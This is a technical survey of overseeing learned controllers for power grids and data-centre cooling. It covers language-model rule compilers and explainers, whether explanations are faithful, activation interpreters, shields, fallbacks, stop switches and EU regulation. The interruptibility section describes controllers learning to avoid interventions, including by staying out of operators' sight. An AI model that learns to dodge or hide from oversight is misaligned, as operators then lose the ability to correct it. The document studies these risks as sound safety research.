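A control room could place a language model between the operator and the learned controller. The language model might turn the operator's words into rules for the controller, describe what the controller has done, or translate the controller's internal activations into text. Engineers can read the rules before they take effect and compare the descriptions with the records, but an account of why the controller acted is much harder to check.

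### Compiling written rules

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, turn laboratory safety rules written for people into monitors for a simulated robot arm. The arm's learned policy works from camera images and its own position, and receives no words. A language model first translates each rule into a fixed set of fields. A rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach becomes:

| Field | Value |
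|---|---|
| Type of rule | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions it covers | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The receiving container must not already hold an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
| Response | Block the action |

An ordinary program then compiles the fields into a monitor, which allows, modifies or blocks each action the policy proposes. The language model takes no part while the robot is moving.

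Translation is the weak point. For rules from a kind of source left out of training, such as safety manuals, the best translator matched the condition exactly in only 23.1 per cent of cases. Some mismatches were harmless, such as "80 < temp" for "temp > 80". The translator was much better at identifying which actions a rule covers.

The paper reports that unsafe events fell from 39.5 to 23.8 per cent "after monitor compilation". Both figures come from runs with monitors, the first using an untrained translator and the second the best trained one, so they don't show how much safer the robot is than with no monitor. A separate test replayed 70 unsafe scenarios and 30 safe ones:

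| Source of the monitors | Unsafe scenarios caught, of 70 | False alarms, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple text-matching program | 34 | 9 |
| Trained language model | 41 | 7 |
| Correct translations by human annotators | 54 | 4 |

The last 16 scenarios needed kinds of monitor that nobody had built, such as one that tracks heat from a chemical reaction, so better translation would not have caught them. In another test, designed to provoke unsafe pouring, the full system cut violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per run. A filter with fixed limits on joints and speed cut them to 0.9 by itself, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the written rules. All the tests were in simulation.

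The same design could handle the shift leader's request about the repair crew: "Keep line 12 below 70 per cent until five o'clock." A translator might pick the wrong line or drop the end time, and the compiler would accept the result because its format was still valid. The control room could guard against this by displaying the compiled rule and running it on yesterday's records to show when it would have intervened.

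Blocking actions is also less useful on a grid. If a monitor stops a robot from pouring, the liquids stay where they are, but line 12 can pass 70 per cent even when the controller does nothing, because demand can rise. Meeting the request would therefore also require changing how the controller chooses its actions, for instance by adding a penalty to its reward.

### Language-model advice during training

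*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to improve a grid controller's training. The controller learns from stored records of its past actions, and it estimates future reward separately from future overloads and voltage violations. Every 200 training steps, the small open model Qwen-2.5-7B reviews actions that earned a low reward. It receives a prompt listing the overloaded lines, abnormal voltages, nearby connections and the poor action, and proposes a replacement. The simulator runs the replacement from the same starting point, and the controller learns from the results of both actions.

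The team compared this method with four others on two Grid2Op grids:

| Method | Steps survived, 36 substations | Time with an overload | Steps survived, 118 substations | Time with an overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learning | 518 | 2.49% | 92 | 1.03% |
| Replacement actions from a physics rule | 514 | 0.45% | 69 | 0.94% |
| Language model not told about safety, with standard learning | 619 | 1.38% | 190 | 0.85% |
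| Language model not told about safety, with safety-aware learning | 684 | 1.50% | 271 | 0.49% |
| Full method | 1,028 | 0.82% | 357 | 0.42% |

The full method survived longest on both grids, though the physics rule produced fewer overloads on the smaller one. The 1,028 steps reported for the smaller grid are hard to interpret because the paper describes its test runs as 864 steps long. On the larger grid, 357 steps is only about 30 hours of a one-week run. Adding the language model increased training time from about 5 hours to 35.

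This method doesn't give operators a way to instruct the controller. The prompt is a template filled with measurements, and the finished controller runs without the language model. Engineers could add a request about line 12 to the template, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that.

The language model writes reasons for its replacements. In one example, it wrote that three neighbouring lines were overloaded, the worst at 143 per cent, and proposed moving two connections to relieve them. Those reasons explain the proposal, but the policy learns only from the resulting numbers and may come to choose the same action in response to something else.

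### Assistants that explain the grid

Two American projects let operators ask questions in ordinary language. *GridMind* (Jin and Kim, 2025) describes a system from Argonne National Laboratory in which language-model agents call conventional engineering programs. One agent finds a low-cost way to run the generators within the grid's limits, and another tests the loss of each component in turn. The system gave correct solutions on standard test grids with every language model the team tried. According to the paper, all numerical results come from tested tools to protect against invented answers.

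eGridGPT comes from the laboratory formerly called NREL, now the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR). Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *eGridGPT*, present it as a virtual assistant for the control room. It reads operating procedures, suggests actions, and simulates them in a digital twin, a physics-based model of the grid. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) identifies emergencies as the time when operators most need help. By June 2026, the project had an alarm tool that runs on a utility's own computers, according to Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*. Choi also lists obstacles, including confidential data that developers cannot train on and extreme events missing from the training data.

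Both systems analyse the grid but do not report a learned controller's reasons. If an operator asked such an assistant why the controller split substation 16, it could run a power-flow calculation and reply that the split took line 12 from 104 to 91 per cent of its limit. That answer would be true and would help the operator decide whether to keep the change, but the controller might have split the substation for a reason unrelated to the line's load, such as the month being January.

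### Do generated explanations match the policy?

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, show how easily a language model can give the wrong reason for a controller's action. In their simulated rescue mission, an engineer robot either clears each pile of rubble as it finds it or explores every room first. The two strategies sometimes lead to the same move. The researchers knew which strategy the robot was following, so they could check each explanation.

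GPT-4 identified the rescue robot's strategy in none of 20 ambiguous cases in which the robot was exploring before clearing rubble. It failed whether it was given only the current situation or also examples of the robot's past behaviour, and answered as if a rescue robot would clear rubble at once. Its accuracy rose to 90 per cent when the researchers distilled the policy into a decision tree and gave GPT-4 the branch that led to the move, though the explanation was then only as faithful to the policy as the tree was.

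The team also asked 29 people to predict the robot's next move. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with the tree-based explanations as with none, and 14 times as high as with explanations based on examples of past behaviour. This suggests that the example-based explanations were worse than none. Yet people liked the two kinds about equally, and could not reliably spot false statements in them. Some preferred an explanation even after noticing that it didn't fit the robot's strategy, because it could have been true of another robot. Operators' approval is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is faithful.

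Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, train a language model to write explanations from which an agent's action can be predicted. The model is given the situation but not the action, and is rewarded when a second language model can infer the true action from its explanation. They tested this on agents in StarCraft battles and on question-answering tasks. People and language models predicted decisions better from these explanations than from those of competing methods. However, a false reason can earn the same reward as the true one if it leads to the same action.

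Explanations can also pass such a test by giving away the answer. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) examined language models' explanations of their own moves in 200 chess puzzles. The move was easy to recover from the full explanation, but after Parfenova removed the hints that named it, the explanation helped only slightly more than the board alone. A grid explanation that mentions "the split at substation 16" would have the same problem.

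### Turning activations into text

An interpreter that reads the controller's activations might avoid guessing. Researchers have built such interpreters mainly for language models. One kind, an *activation oracle*, is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. The oracle is usually a further-trained copy of the model it examines (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026).

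A *natural language autoencoder* has one part that describes an activation in English and another that estimates the original activation from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that both parts first train on activations paired with summaries of the preceding text. This method doesn't transfer directly to a grid controller, because a copy of the controller can't write and there is no preceding text to summarise.

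The closest attempt with a network that never learned language seems to be in chess. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connected a small language model to Leela, a strong chess network that outputs only moves and winning chances. At first they trained only the connection between the two networks, using questions that a program could answer. The questions progressed from which pieces were on the board to what would be possible several moves later. The combined system, QUEEN, then learned to write explanations.

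QUEEN clearly used Leela's activations. An early version had a chess rating of 1,782, but only 514 when the researchers replaced the activations with a written list of the pieces. After further training, QUEEN reached 2,697, close to a typical grandmaster's rating on the same scale.

But QUEEN explains its own move, which may differ from Leela's. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, it chose a different move from Leela 53.8 per cent of the time. This is a drawback for oversight, because an operator needs to know why the controller in charge of the equipment acted. Bhaskar and colleagues welcome the difference as a sign that QUEEN does not copy Leela's move and invent a justification. QUEEN's explanations also scored only 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess concepts, partly because they described patterns that weren't there.

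A similar system for a grid could learn from questions about line loadings and the effects of switching, since a simulator can supply the answers. No one seems to have published an attempt on controllers for grids, computer networks or logistics. To succeed, the interpreter would have to predict what the existing controller does in new situations better than an equally capable language model that is given the same measurements and actions but not the controller's activations.

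### The case against trusting the interpreter

A language model that examines a copy of itself might have *privileged access*, meaning that it can use information about its own workings that outsiders can't reliably get from its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on neural networks' internals, reports that interpreters usually work better when they start as copies of the model they examine. A language model that interprets a grid controller can't start as a copy of it. Its training text includes a great deal about how engineers run grids, so it can give a plausible reason for the controller's action without using any information from the controller's activations.

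Even interpreters of language models have this problem. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a scoring method based on rebuilding the activation scored the true description higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored the true description higher than fluent versions of it with one to four false claims only 56 to 64 per cent of the time. A description can therefore contain enough detail to identify an activation and still include false statements. Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that standard training made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more unsupported details. A different training method kept the benefit and limited the added errors.

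Other answers are too generic to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers had this problem.

### Testing an account of one decision

Defenders of these interpreters can reply that an account needn't come from privileged access if it makes correct predictions. Suppose a controller splits substation 16 on a January evening, when line 12 is at 98 per cent of its limit. The interpreter's account is that the controller was relieving line 12 and that the date played no part. An engineer can turn this into predictions and rerun the policy:

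| Change to the input | Prediction from the account | What the policy does |
|---|---|---|
| None | Splits substation 16 | Splits substation 16 |
| Less demand nearby, so line 12 is at 70 per cent | Does something else | Splits substation 16 |
| Date changed to July, everything else the same | Splits substation 16 | Does nothing |

In this invented case, the account is wrong about both changes. The policy is relying on the date, and the interpreter has given the reason a grid engineer would have had. For the second row, the engineer should recalculate all the power flows with the lower demand instead of changing one reading.

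One decision can't show whether the interpreter is generally reliable. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives a design for a larger test on language models. A predictor estimates whether a change to the input would change the model's behaviour, first from the written record alone and then with tools that read activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the tools did not improve the estimates.

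For the grid, engineers could use 200 changes, hide the results, and compare the interpreter with a language model that isn't given the activations. If the interpreter gets 164 right and the other model 160, both are doing well, but the activations may be adding nothing. If they give different answers on 24 changes, with the interpreter right on 14 and the other model on 10, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. A score of 176 to 150 would be much better evidence that the interpreter was getting useful information from the activations.

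*Would this change your answer?* acknowledges that an engineer who can rerun the policy doesn't need an interpreter to predict the result. An interpreter would be more useful for suggesting changes that nobody had thought to try. If it reported that the controller relied on the date, an engineer could check in seconds. Operators would most want an explanation in a situation unlike any that engineers had simulated, but a good score on ordinary evenings is weak evidence that the interpreter would be right during an ice storm.

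## How can a controller be corrected, overridden or stopped?

An operator who distrusts a controller's action needs a way to change it, whether or not anyone can explain why the controller chose it. The fastest methods remove an option before the controller can choose it. The slowest method is to train a new policy, which can take weeks.

| Intervention | When it takes effect | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
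| Mask: remove forbidden actions from the policy's options | Before each decision | Rules that depend only on the action and the present state |
| Shield: check the proposed action and replace it if it is unsafe | Within one decision | A model that predicts the result, and a safe alternative |
| Fallback: hand over to a simpler trusted controller | Seconds to minutes, depending on the equipment | A condition from which the fallback can still recover |
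| Override by an operator | Minutes | Someone who notices, knows what to do and has time to do it |
| Rollback to an earlier model | Minutes to hours | A stored version that still suits the equipment |
| Retraining | A day to several weeks | Data that show the fault, and new tests |

Only masks and shields are fast enough to correct each decision of a controller that acts every few milliseconds.

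### Masks and shields

A mask sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and rescales the rest. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the mask forbids the most likely one, the other two rise to 0.67 and 0.33. The policy can't choose a forbidden action, however high that action's expected reward. But engineers must know in advance which actions to forbid and when.

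Many limits concern results instead of actions. "Never run more than three pumps" can be a mask, while "keep the room below 30°C" requires a prediction. A shield, also called a safety filter, makes the prediction and then the smallest correction that keeps the equipment safe:

$$a_t = \arg\min_{a} \lVert a - \tilde a_t \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(s_t, a) \in \mathcal{C}$$

Here $\tilde a_t$ is the action the policy proposes, $f$ is a model that predicts the next state, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of safe states. If the proposed action is safe, the filter leaves it unchanged. The filter depends on the model's accuracy, and it fails if no available action leads to a safe state. Engineers therefore have to choose $\mathcal{C}$ so that from every state in it, at least one action keeps the system inside $\mathcal{C}$.

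Some evidence from data-centre cooling suggests that correcting a controller's actions works better than penalising bad results in its reward. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a controller that first learned by imitation and then had its actions corrected by a separate step. It had far fewer temperature violations than controllers trained with reward penalties, and still saved substantial power. The imitation learning may explain part of the improvement.

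### A filter for one server room

Suppose that servers warm a room by 2°C in every five-minute step, and that the cooling can remove up to 3°C per step:

$$T_{t+1} = T_t + 2 - a_t, \qquad 0 \le a_t \le 3$$

The limit is 30°C. The room is at 29°C, and the policy proposes $a = 0.5$ to save energy. That would take the room to 30.5°C, so the filter raises the cooling to $a = 1$, which is just enough to keep the room from exceeding 30°C.

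A *control barrier function* keeps the room from rushing up to the limit like this. It is a number $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge, here $h = 30 - T$. The filter then requires

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\kappa)\, h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \kappa \le 1$$

so each step can use up at most a fraction $\kappa$ of the remaining margin. With $\kappa = 0.5$, a room at 29°C may warm only to 29.5°C in the next step, then to 29.75°C, and so on. The filter asks for cooling of 1.5 now and 1.75 next time, well within what the equipment can do. Setting $\kappa$ to 1 gives the simple filter again.

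Real cooling equipment can't change level instantly, which makes the safe set harder to choose. Suppose the cooling is at 0.5 and can rise by only 0.5 per step. From 29°C, the filter raises it to 1 and the room reaches 30°C, which passes the check. In the next step the cooling can reach only 1.5, so the room warms to 30.5°C. The filter approved a state from which it could not keep the room within the limit.

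Even if the cooling rises as fast as it can from 0.5, the room will warm by 1°C and then by another 0.5°C before it levels off, so at that cooling level it is safe only up to 28.5°C. A correct barrier function must include both the cooling level and the temperature. On a grid, the equivalent calculation involves thousands of quantities, and engineers can rarely work out the safe set exactly.

### A shield on a power grid

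Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield that simulates one step ahead and vetoes any action that would put a power line over its limit. In the main system, the shield checks the choices of a learned policy that picks from a short list of switching actions. Malik compared this two-level system with a "flat" policy, which chooses grid actions directly.

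The policies trained on a small grid with 14 substations. In one test on that grid, Malik forced a line out of service and ran each controller for up to 200 steps, or about 17 hours. In a second test, the controllers ran a larger grid with 59 lines, which they had not trained on.

| Controller | Line outage: steps survived | Average peak loading | Vetoes per run | Unseen grid: steps survived | Average peak loading | Vetoes per run |
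|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Flat policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Two levels, no shield | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Two levels with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The shield made the flat policy last three times as long after an outage, but lines still exceeded their limits, with an average peak loading of 1.14. Malik calls the constraints "hard invariants", but a shield can't enforce a limit that the outage has already broken if no available action would restore it.

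The two-level system did much better, with only one veto in every four runs. Its learned policy must have chosen nearly all the actions itself, but the results don't show how it would have performed without the shield.

Every controller survived to the end on the unseen grid, including the flat policy with no protection, so the transfer is less impressive than it sounds. The flat policy also had a lower peak loading than two of the other three controllers. A harder test, with outages on the unseen grid, would be more informative.

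The paper is also unclear about what the shield does after a veto. The main text says it searches for the safe action closest to the proposed one, but the appendix says it takes no action. These two versions would behave very differently on an overloaded grid. For future work, Malik suggests simulating several steps ahead to catch overloads that develop slowly.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

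The *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, replaces the whole controller when necessary, rather than correcting one action at a time as a filter does. It has a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple one that engineers trust, and a switch between them. Engineers work out the *recovery region*, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system within every limit. The switch lets the high-performance controller act as long as its next action would leave the system in that region.

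In the server room, the simple controller might raise the cooling as fast as it can until the temperature stops rising. Suppose the room is at 27°C with cooling at 0.5, and the learned controller proposes no change. The room would reach 28.5°C, the edge of the recovery region, so the switch allows it. At the next step, the learned controller again proposes no change. That would take the room to 30°C with cooling still at 0.5, when it would be too late to recover, so the switch immediately hands control to the simple controller. The simple controller raises the cooling to 1, 1.5 and then 2, and the room warms to 29.5°C, then to 30°C, where it stays.

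With this design, engineers have to verify only the simple controller, the switch and the model used to define the recovery region, and don't have to prove anything about the neural network. Rotman's video controller also switched to a simple rule, but its triggers detected unfamiliar conditions rather than the last moment at which the rule could still recover.

### The record in data-centre cooling

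Cooling is one of the few fields where learned controllers have run expensive equipment for years with such safeguards. In 2016, Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff. The staff learned some useful practices from it, such as spreading the load over more machines, but found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out. By 2018, the system was setting the controls itself, as Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*.

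Every five minutes, it collected readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use and temperature, and chose the best one that met its safety constraints. Google listed eight safeguards:

- The system estimated its own uncertainty and discarded actions it had little confidence in.
- Two separate checks, one in the cloud and one at the data centre, compared each action with operators' limits.
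- Software watched continuously for broken constraints.
- If the system broke one, control moved automatically to a neutral state.
- The transfer was gradual, to avoid sudden changes.
- The cloud system and the equipment stayed in constant contact.
- Conventional rules stood ready as a backup.
- Operators could override any action or leave AI control at any time.

Google also confined the system to a narrower range of conditions than the equipment could handle, giving up some savings for safety. Cooling efficiency was 12 per cent better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30 per cent better nine months later. Other changes may have contributed to the improvement, because these figures don't compare the system with similar buildings run under the old rules at the same time.

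Sources disagree on whether the system counts as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* leaves it out for lack of a public primary source showing that it was more than prediction and optimisation. But *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes its algorithm as similar to Google's.

### Two commercial buildings

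Luo's team, from DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane, ran a learned controller on the cooling plants of a university and a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, control alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's rule-based program. They discarded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller used 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the complex. It saved the most energy in cool weather with low demand, and the trials avoided the hottest part of the year, so savings over a full year might be smaller.

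At each step, the controller generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings and used ten neural networks to predict the results. It rejected any combination for which

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma > u$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction for a measurement, $\sigma$ is the disagreement between the networks, and $u$ is the limit. With $\alpha = 1$ and a water-temperature limit of 45°F, a prediction of 44.2°F passes if the networks differ by 0.5°F but fails if they differ by 1.2°F. On 5 per cent of steps, or about 14 times a day, the controller deliberately tried a promising but uncertain option to learn from it.

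Writing down the limits was a large part of the work. The building managers could recognise unsafe situations when they saw them, but had never had to list them all in advance. The final list had 59 constraints on actions and 24 on measurements. Some constraints conflicted, leaving no permitted action, and control returned to the rule-based program until the engineers found the conflict. Others were so tight that the rule-based program violated them too.

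A less visible problem came from the training data. The rule-based program had nearly always used the same settings, so the networks learned to predict energy use from weather and demand alone. Their predictions were accurate but useless for choosing settings, because changing the settings didn't affect them. The engineers found this by changing one setting at a time, such as running one chiller (a water-cooling machine) instead of two, and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as they expected. These checks became the main test for new models. The team also stopped training on the old program's records, although these outnumbered its other records about ten to one.

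The learned controller switched off automatically if it broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or could not find an action. Either company could also switch it off by hand. Only a person could then switch it back on, which gave engineers a chance to find the cause.

### What has been deployed since

The best-documented trial in a working data centre is in China. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller entirely on past operating records, without a simulator. The operator first let it run only four of the eleven cooling units in a room, then six, then all of them. Over 2,000 hours in 2024, it saved 14 to 21 per cent of cooling energy and never exceeded the temperature limit. The largest savings came from autumn runs that the team compared with conventional control in May, so the season may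 explain part of them. By the rule of thumb for records without violations, 2,000 such hours are compatible with up to 13 hours of violations a year.

The team also compared methods on a small test installation with 22 servers. Two competing learning methods used little energy but often let the air get too warm, which is the usual way an energy-saving controller cuts energy use without doing its job.

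Meta has used a learned controller at the largest scale. Its *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot, begun in 2021, in which a learned policy directly set the airflow in one group of data centres. The policy cut fan energy by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent on average, and temperatures stayed within the permitted range. It learned in a physics-based simulator, which could include weather the buildings had not yet experienced. According to Meta's *Closed Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), the company has since extended the approach to its air-cooled data centres, though most of its newest AI data centres use liquid cooling. Neither account explains how staff take back control.

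Other projects are more cautious. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach that keeps a collection of learned policies, tests them in a digital twin and has experts check them before they run the real equipment. The approach saved up to 4.09 per cent of energy in a working cooling system. The paper also cites industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76 per cent in 2022 to 58 per cent in 2024. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* reports a joint proof-of-concept trial due to start in July 2026.

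### How long is there to act?

Switching off a learned controller doesn't switch off the heat from the servers. The time available depends on how close the controller has let the room get to its limit:

$$t_{\text{available}} = \frac{T_{\max} - T}{\text{warming rate}}$$

Suppose the controller fails, cooling stops and the room warms by 0.4°C a minute. It may take five minutes for the next reading to show the fault, three for an operator to respond and four for the backup cooling to start, a total of 12 minutes.

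| Room temperature when cooling stops | Time until 30°C | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 24°C | 15 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 25.2°C | 12 minutes | None |
| 27°C | 7.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes too late |

A controller that saves energy by letting the room run at 27°C leaves its operator too little time to respond. A temperature limit would not reveal this, because 27°C is an acceptable temperature. Engineers could require a cooler room or shorten the response. With readings every minute and an automatic fallback, the total response time falls to five minutes, and the room can safely run at up to 28°C. Google's narrower operating range may have given operators more time to respond, though the company described it only as a trade-off between savings and risk.

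A fallback may also inherit equipment that it can't change quickly. In Luo's trials, each chiller could turn on and off no more than once every two hours, to protect the machinery. If a learned controller turned a chiller off just before failing, and the same rule applied to its replacement, the building might be one chiller short for nearly two hours. On a Grid2Op grid, if a learned controller had split six substations, a fallback would need half an hour to restore the normal layout at one substation per step, and an overloaded line would trip long before then.

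### Switching back and forth

Even two good controllers can do harm if they take turns too often. Consider two aisles in a server room whose temperatures are $x$ and $y$ degrees away from their targets. Controller A corrects both errors, but in doing so pushes twice the second aisle's error into the first. Controller B does the reverse:

$$\text{A: } (x, y) \to (2y,\, 0) \qquad\qquad \text{B: } (x, y) \to (0,\, 2x)$$

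Either controller alone removes any error within two steps. If they alternate, starting with B and an error of 1°C in the first aisle, the error doubles at every step, to (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8) and so on. This example is artificially simple, but a switch with a single threshold can cause the same alternation on real equipment. The fallback cools the room to just below the threshold, the learned controller takes over and warms it again, and the cycle repeats.

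Engineers can prevent repeated switching between controllers by setting separate thresholds for leaving the learned controller and returning to it, such as 28°C and 25°C, or by setting a minimum time under each controller. Google's gradual transfers and Trane's manual switch serve a similar purpose. A manual switch is the safest of these, but the building may run less efficiently for hours until someone approves the return.

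### Rolling back and retraining

Rolling back to an earlier model may not work if the equipment has changed since that model was in use, even though rollback looks like the simplest correction. At one of the plants in Luo's trials, a sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The learned controller picked up this offset and set the chiller to 47°F, so that the main pipe reached exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it depended heavily on the main sensor being the accurate one.

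Suppose that engineers then recalibrate the chiller's sensor, retrain the controller, and later roll back to the old model because of an unrelated fault. The old model sets the chiller to 47°F again, and this time the water really is at 47°F. A stored model therefore needs a record of the calibrations, equipment and software it was trained with, and it should pass current tests before engineers put it back into use. Rolling back a recommender also doesn't undo the faulty version's effects on users, a limitation it shares with emergency changes to ranking.

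Retraining can remove the cause of a fault, but it creates a new policy that may have new faults. Luo's team retrained every day with the latest data, which helped the controller adapt when a cleaned heat exchanger suddenly worked better. But each day's controller was slightly different from the one they had watched the day before. Changing the network's internal activations directly would be quicker than retraining, but in the maze experiments it gave only partial control.

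### Do interruptions change what a controller learns?

A controller that keeps learning while it runs may learn from being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, the average reward for carrying boxes is now 0.5. The robot therefore learns to stay inside, which nobody wanted, because the interruptions have become part of the task.

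Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Two classic methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of an action from its immediate reward and the value of what comes next:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

Q-learning updates an action's estimated value as if the best available action will follow it. Sarsa uses the action that did follow, $a_{t+1}$, even if an operator imposed it. Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, the controller's best next action is worth 10 and the operator's replacement is worth 4. Q-learning moves its estimate toward 10, and Sarsa moves its estimate toward 4.6. Over many interruptions, a Sarsa controller will learn to avoid situations in which operators tend to step in, either by behaving better or by staying out of their sight.

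Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is *safely interruptible*, meaning that in the long run it learns to act as if nobody would interrupt it again. Sarsa is not, but a small change makes it so, which is to update its estimate with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the operator's. The proofs assume that interruptions change only the controller's actions, and that the controller still tries every action in every state infinitely often. An operator who always steps in at the same point would break the second condition, so a press of the button must sometimes have no effect, even in an emergency. The chance that it works has to start below 1 and rise slowly towards 1.

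"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, such as the PPO that Malik and the RL2Grid team used, can be made safe to interrupt in the same way. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted periods from the training data is likely to introduce a bias of its own. If a controller doesn't learn while it runs, interruptions can bias its learning only when engineers retrain it on records that include them.

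Safe interruptibility also has a drawback, which is that a robot that doesn't learn from interruptions will keep going out in the rain, and someone will have to keep fetching it. The theory assumes that the reward function is already correct, so the controller has nothing to learn from being stopped. Methods that treat overrides as training data make the opposite assumption. Engineers therefore need to record why each override happened. The controller should learn from an override that stopped it from overloading a line, but not from one made because a crew was working near the line.

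### When does intervening help?

An alarm usually tells the operator that failure is likely if the controller carries on. The operator's decision depends on something else, which is how much better things would go after an intervention:

$$\tau(s) = Q_{\text{intervene}}(s) - Q_{\text{continue}}(s)$$

An alarm based only on a learned controller's chance of failure responds the same way whether or not the fallback would do better. Suppose that avoiding a blackout is worth 100 points and handing over to the fallback subtracts 5. If the controller has an 80 per cent chance of failing and the fallback has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, handing over gains 55 points on average. If the controller is just as likely to fail but the grid is already in such a bad state that the fallback has only a 15 per cent chance of succeeding, handing over loses 10 points on average.

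In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents doing simulated household tasks. They replayed each task to the same point and compared letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert and giving up. When the predicted chance of failure was above 70 per cent, handing over was best in 46 per cent of cases and giving up in 48 per cent. Making the predicted probabilities more accurate didn't help to choose between these two options, because cases where handing over was best still had similar scores to those where giving up was best.

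Training the monitor on the results of intervening cut the average shortfall relative to the best choice from 0.51 to 0.09, with the same inputs and the same type of model. In a live test on 300 new tasks, a stronger model took over when needed. A monitor trained this way handed over less often than one based on the chance of failure (35 per cent of tasks against 48), and more of the tasks succeeded (45 per cent against 37).

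These agents used language, and they could abandon a task without causing further harm. For a grid operator, the nearest equivalent is deliberately cutting off some customers, which is itself harmful. But the method suits learned controllers well, because engineers can restart a grid simulator from the same state as often as they like and compare the learned controller, the fallback and a proposed override. The comparison will be least reliable in the worst emergencies, when voltages collapse or equipment behaves in ways the simulator doesn't represent.

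## What do laws and industry rules require?

Engineers have mostly added shields, logs and stop switches to learned controllers by choice. The European Union's AI Act will require measures like these from December 2027, but only for controllers that count as high-risk. Large platforms already have legal duties for their recommenders under the EU's Digital Services Act. The United States has binding rules for running the power grid, but its main guidance on AI in control rooms is voluntary.

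### Which controllers does the AI Act cover?

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, including AI systems intended as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, in road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now counts if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely to improve performance or efficiency don't count unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

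That exception matters because companies usually present learned controllers as optimisers. A grid company might buy a switching controller to save money on redispatch, but if the controller failed it could black out a hospital, so the company would struggle to argue that the controller was only an optimiser.

The European Commission's draft guidelines add the condition that the organisation using the system must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU law, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at a national transmission company and unregulated at a small distributor.

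The first three rows below come from the Commission's examples in the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*. The other rows are inferences from the wording of the law and the guidelines.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Program that adjusts traffic lights | Yes | Direct effect on road safety |
| Anomaly detector for critical grid functions | Yes | Supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown |
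| Forecaster of electricity demand | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Grid controller that switches lines itself | Probably | Its failure could cut off supply |
| Data-centre cooling controller | Unclear | Depends partly on whether independent safety systems would catch a failure |
| Congestion control | Probably not | The Commission treats network optimisation as a matter of service quality |
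| Stock ordering | No | Not on the list |
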